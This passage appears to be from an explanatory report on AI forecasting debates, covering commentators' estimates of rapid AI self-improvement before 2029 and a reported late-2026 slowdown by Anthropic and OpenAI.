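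Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other people who shortened their forecasts in November were reacting to the same report. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. Lambert (2026) had already warned in September, in *Where I stand on RSI*, that the culture of the leading laboratories amplifies alarm, and noted that the dangers people loudly predicted in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

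Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, falls between the two groups. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, a deliberate slowdown could be the reason, though critics may count the absence as support for the fourth premise. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI then joined it in calling for a slower pace.
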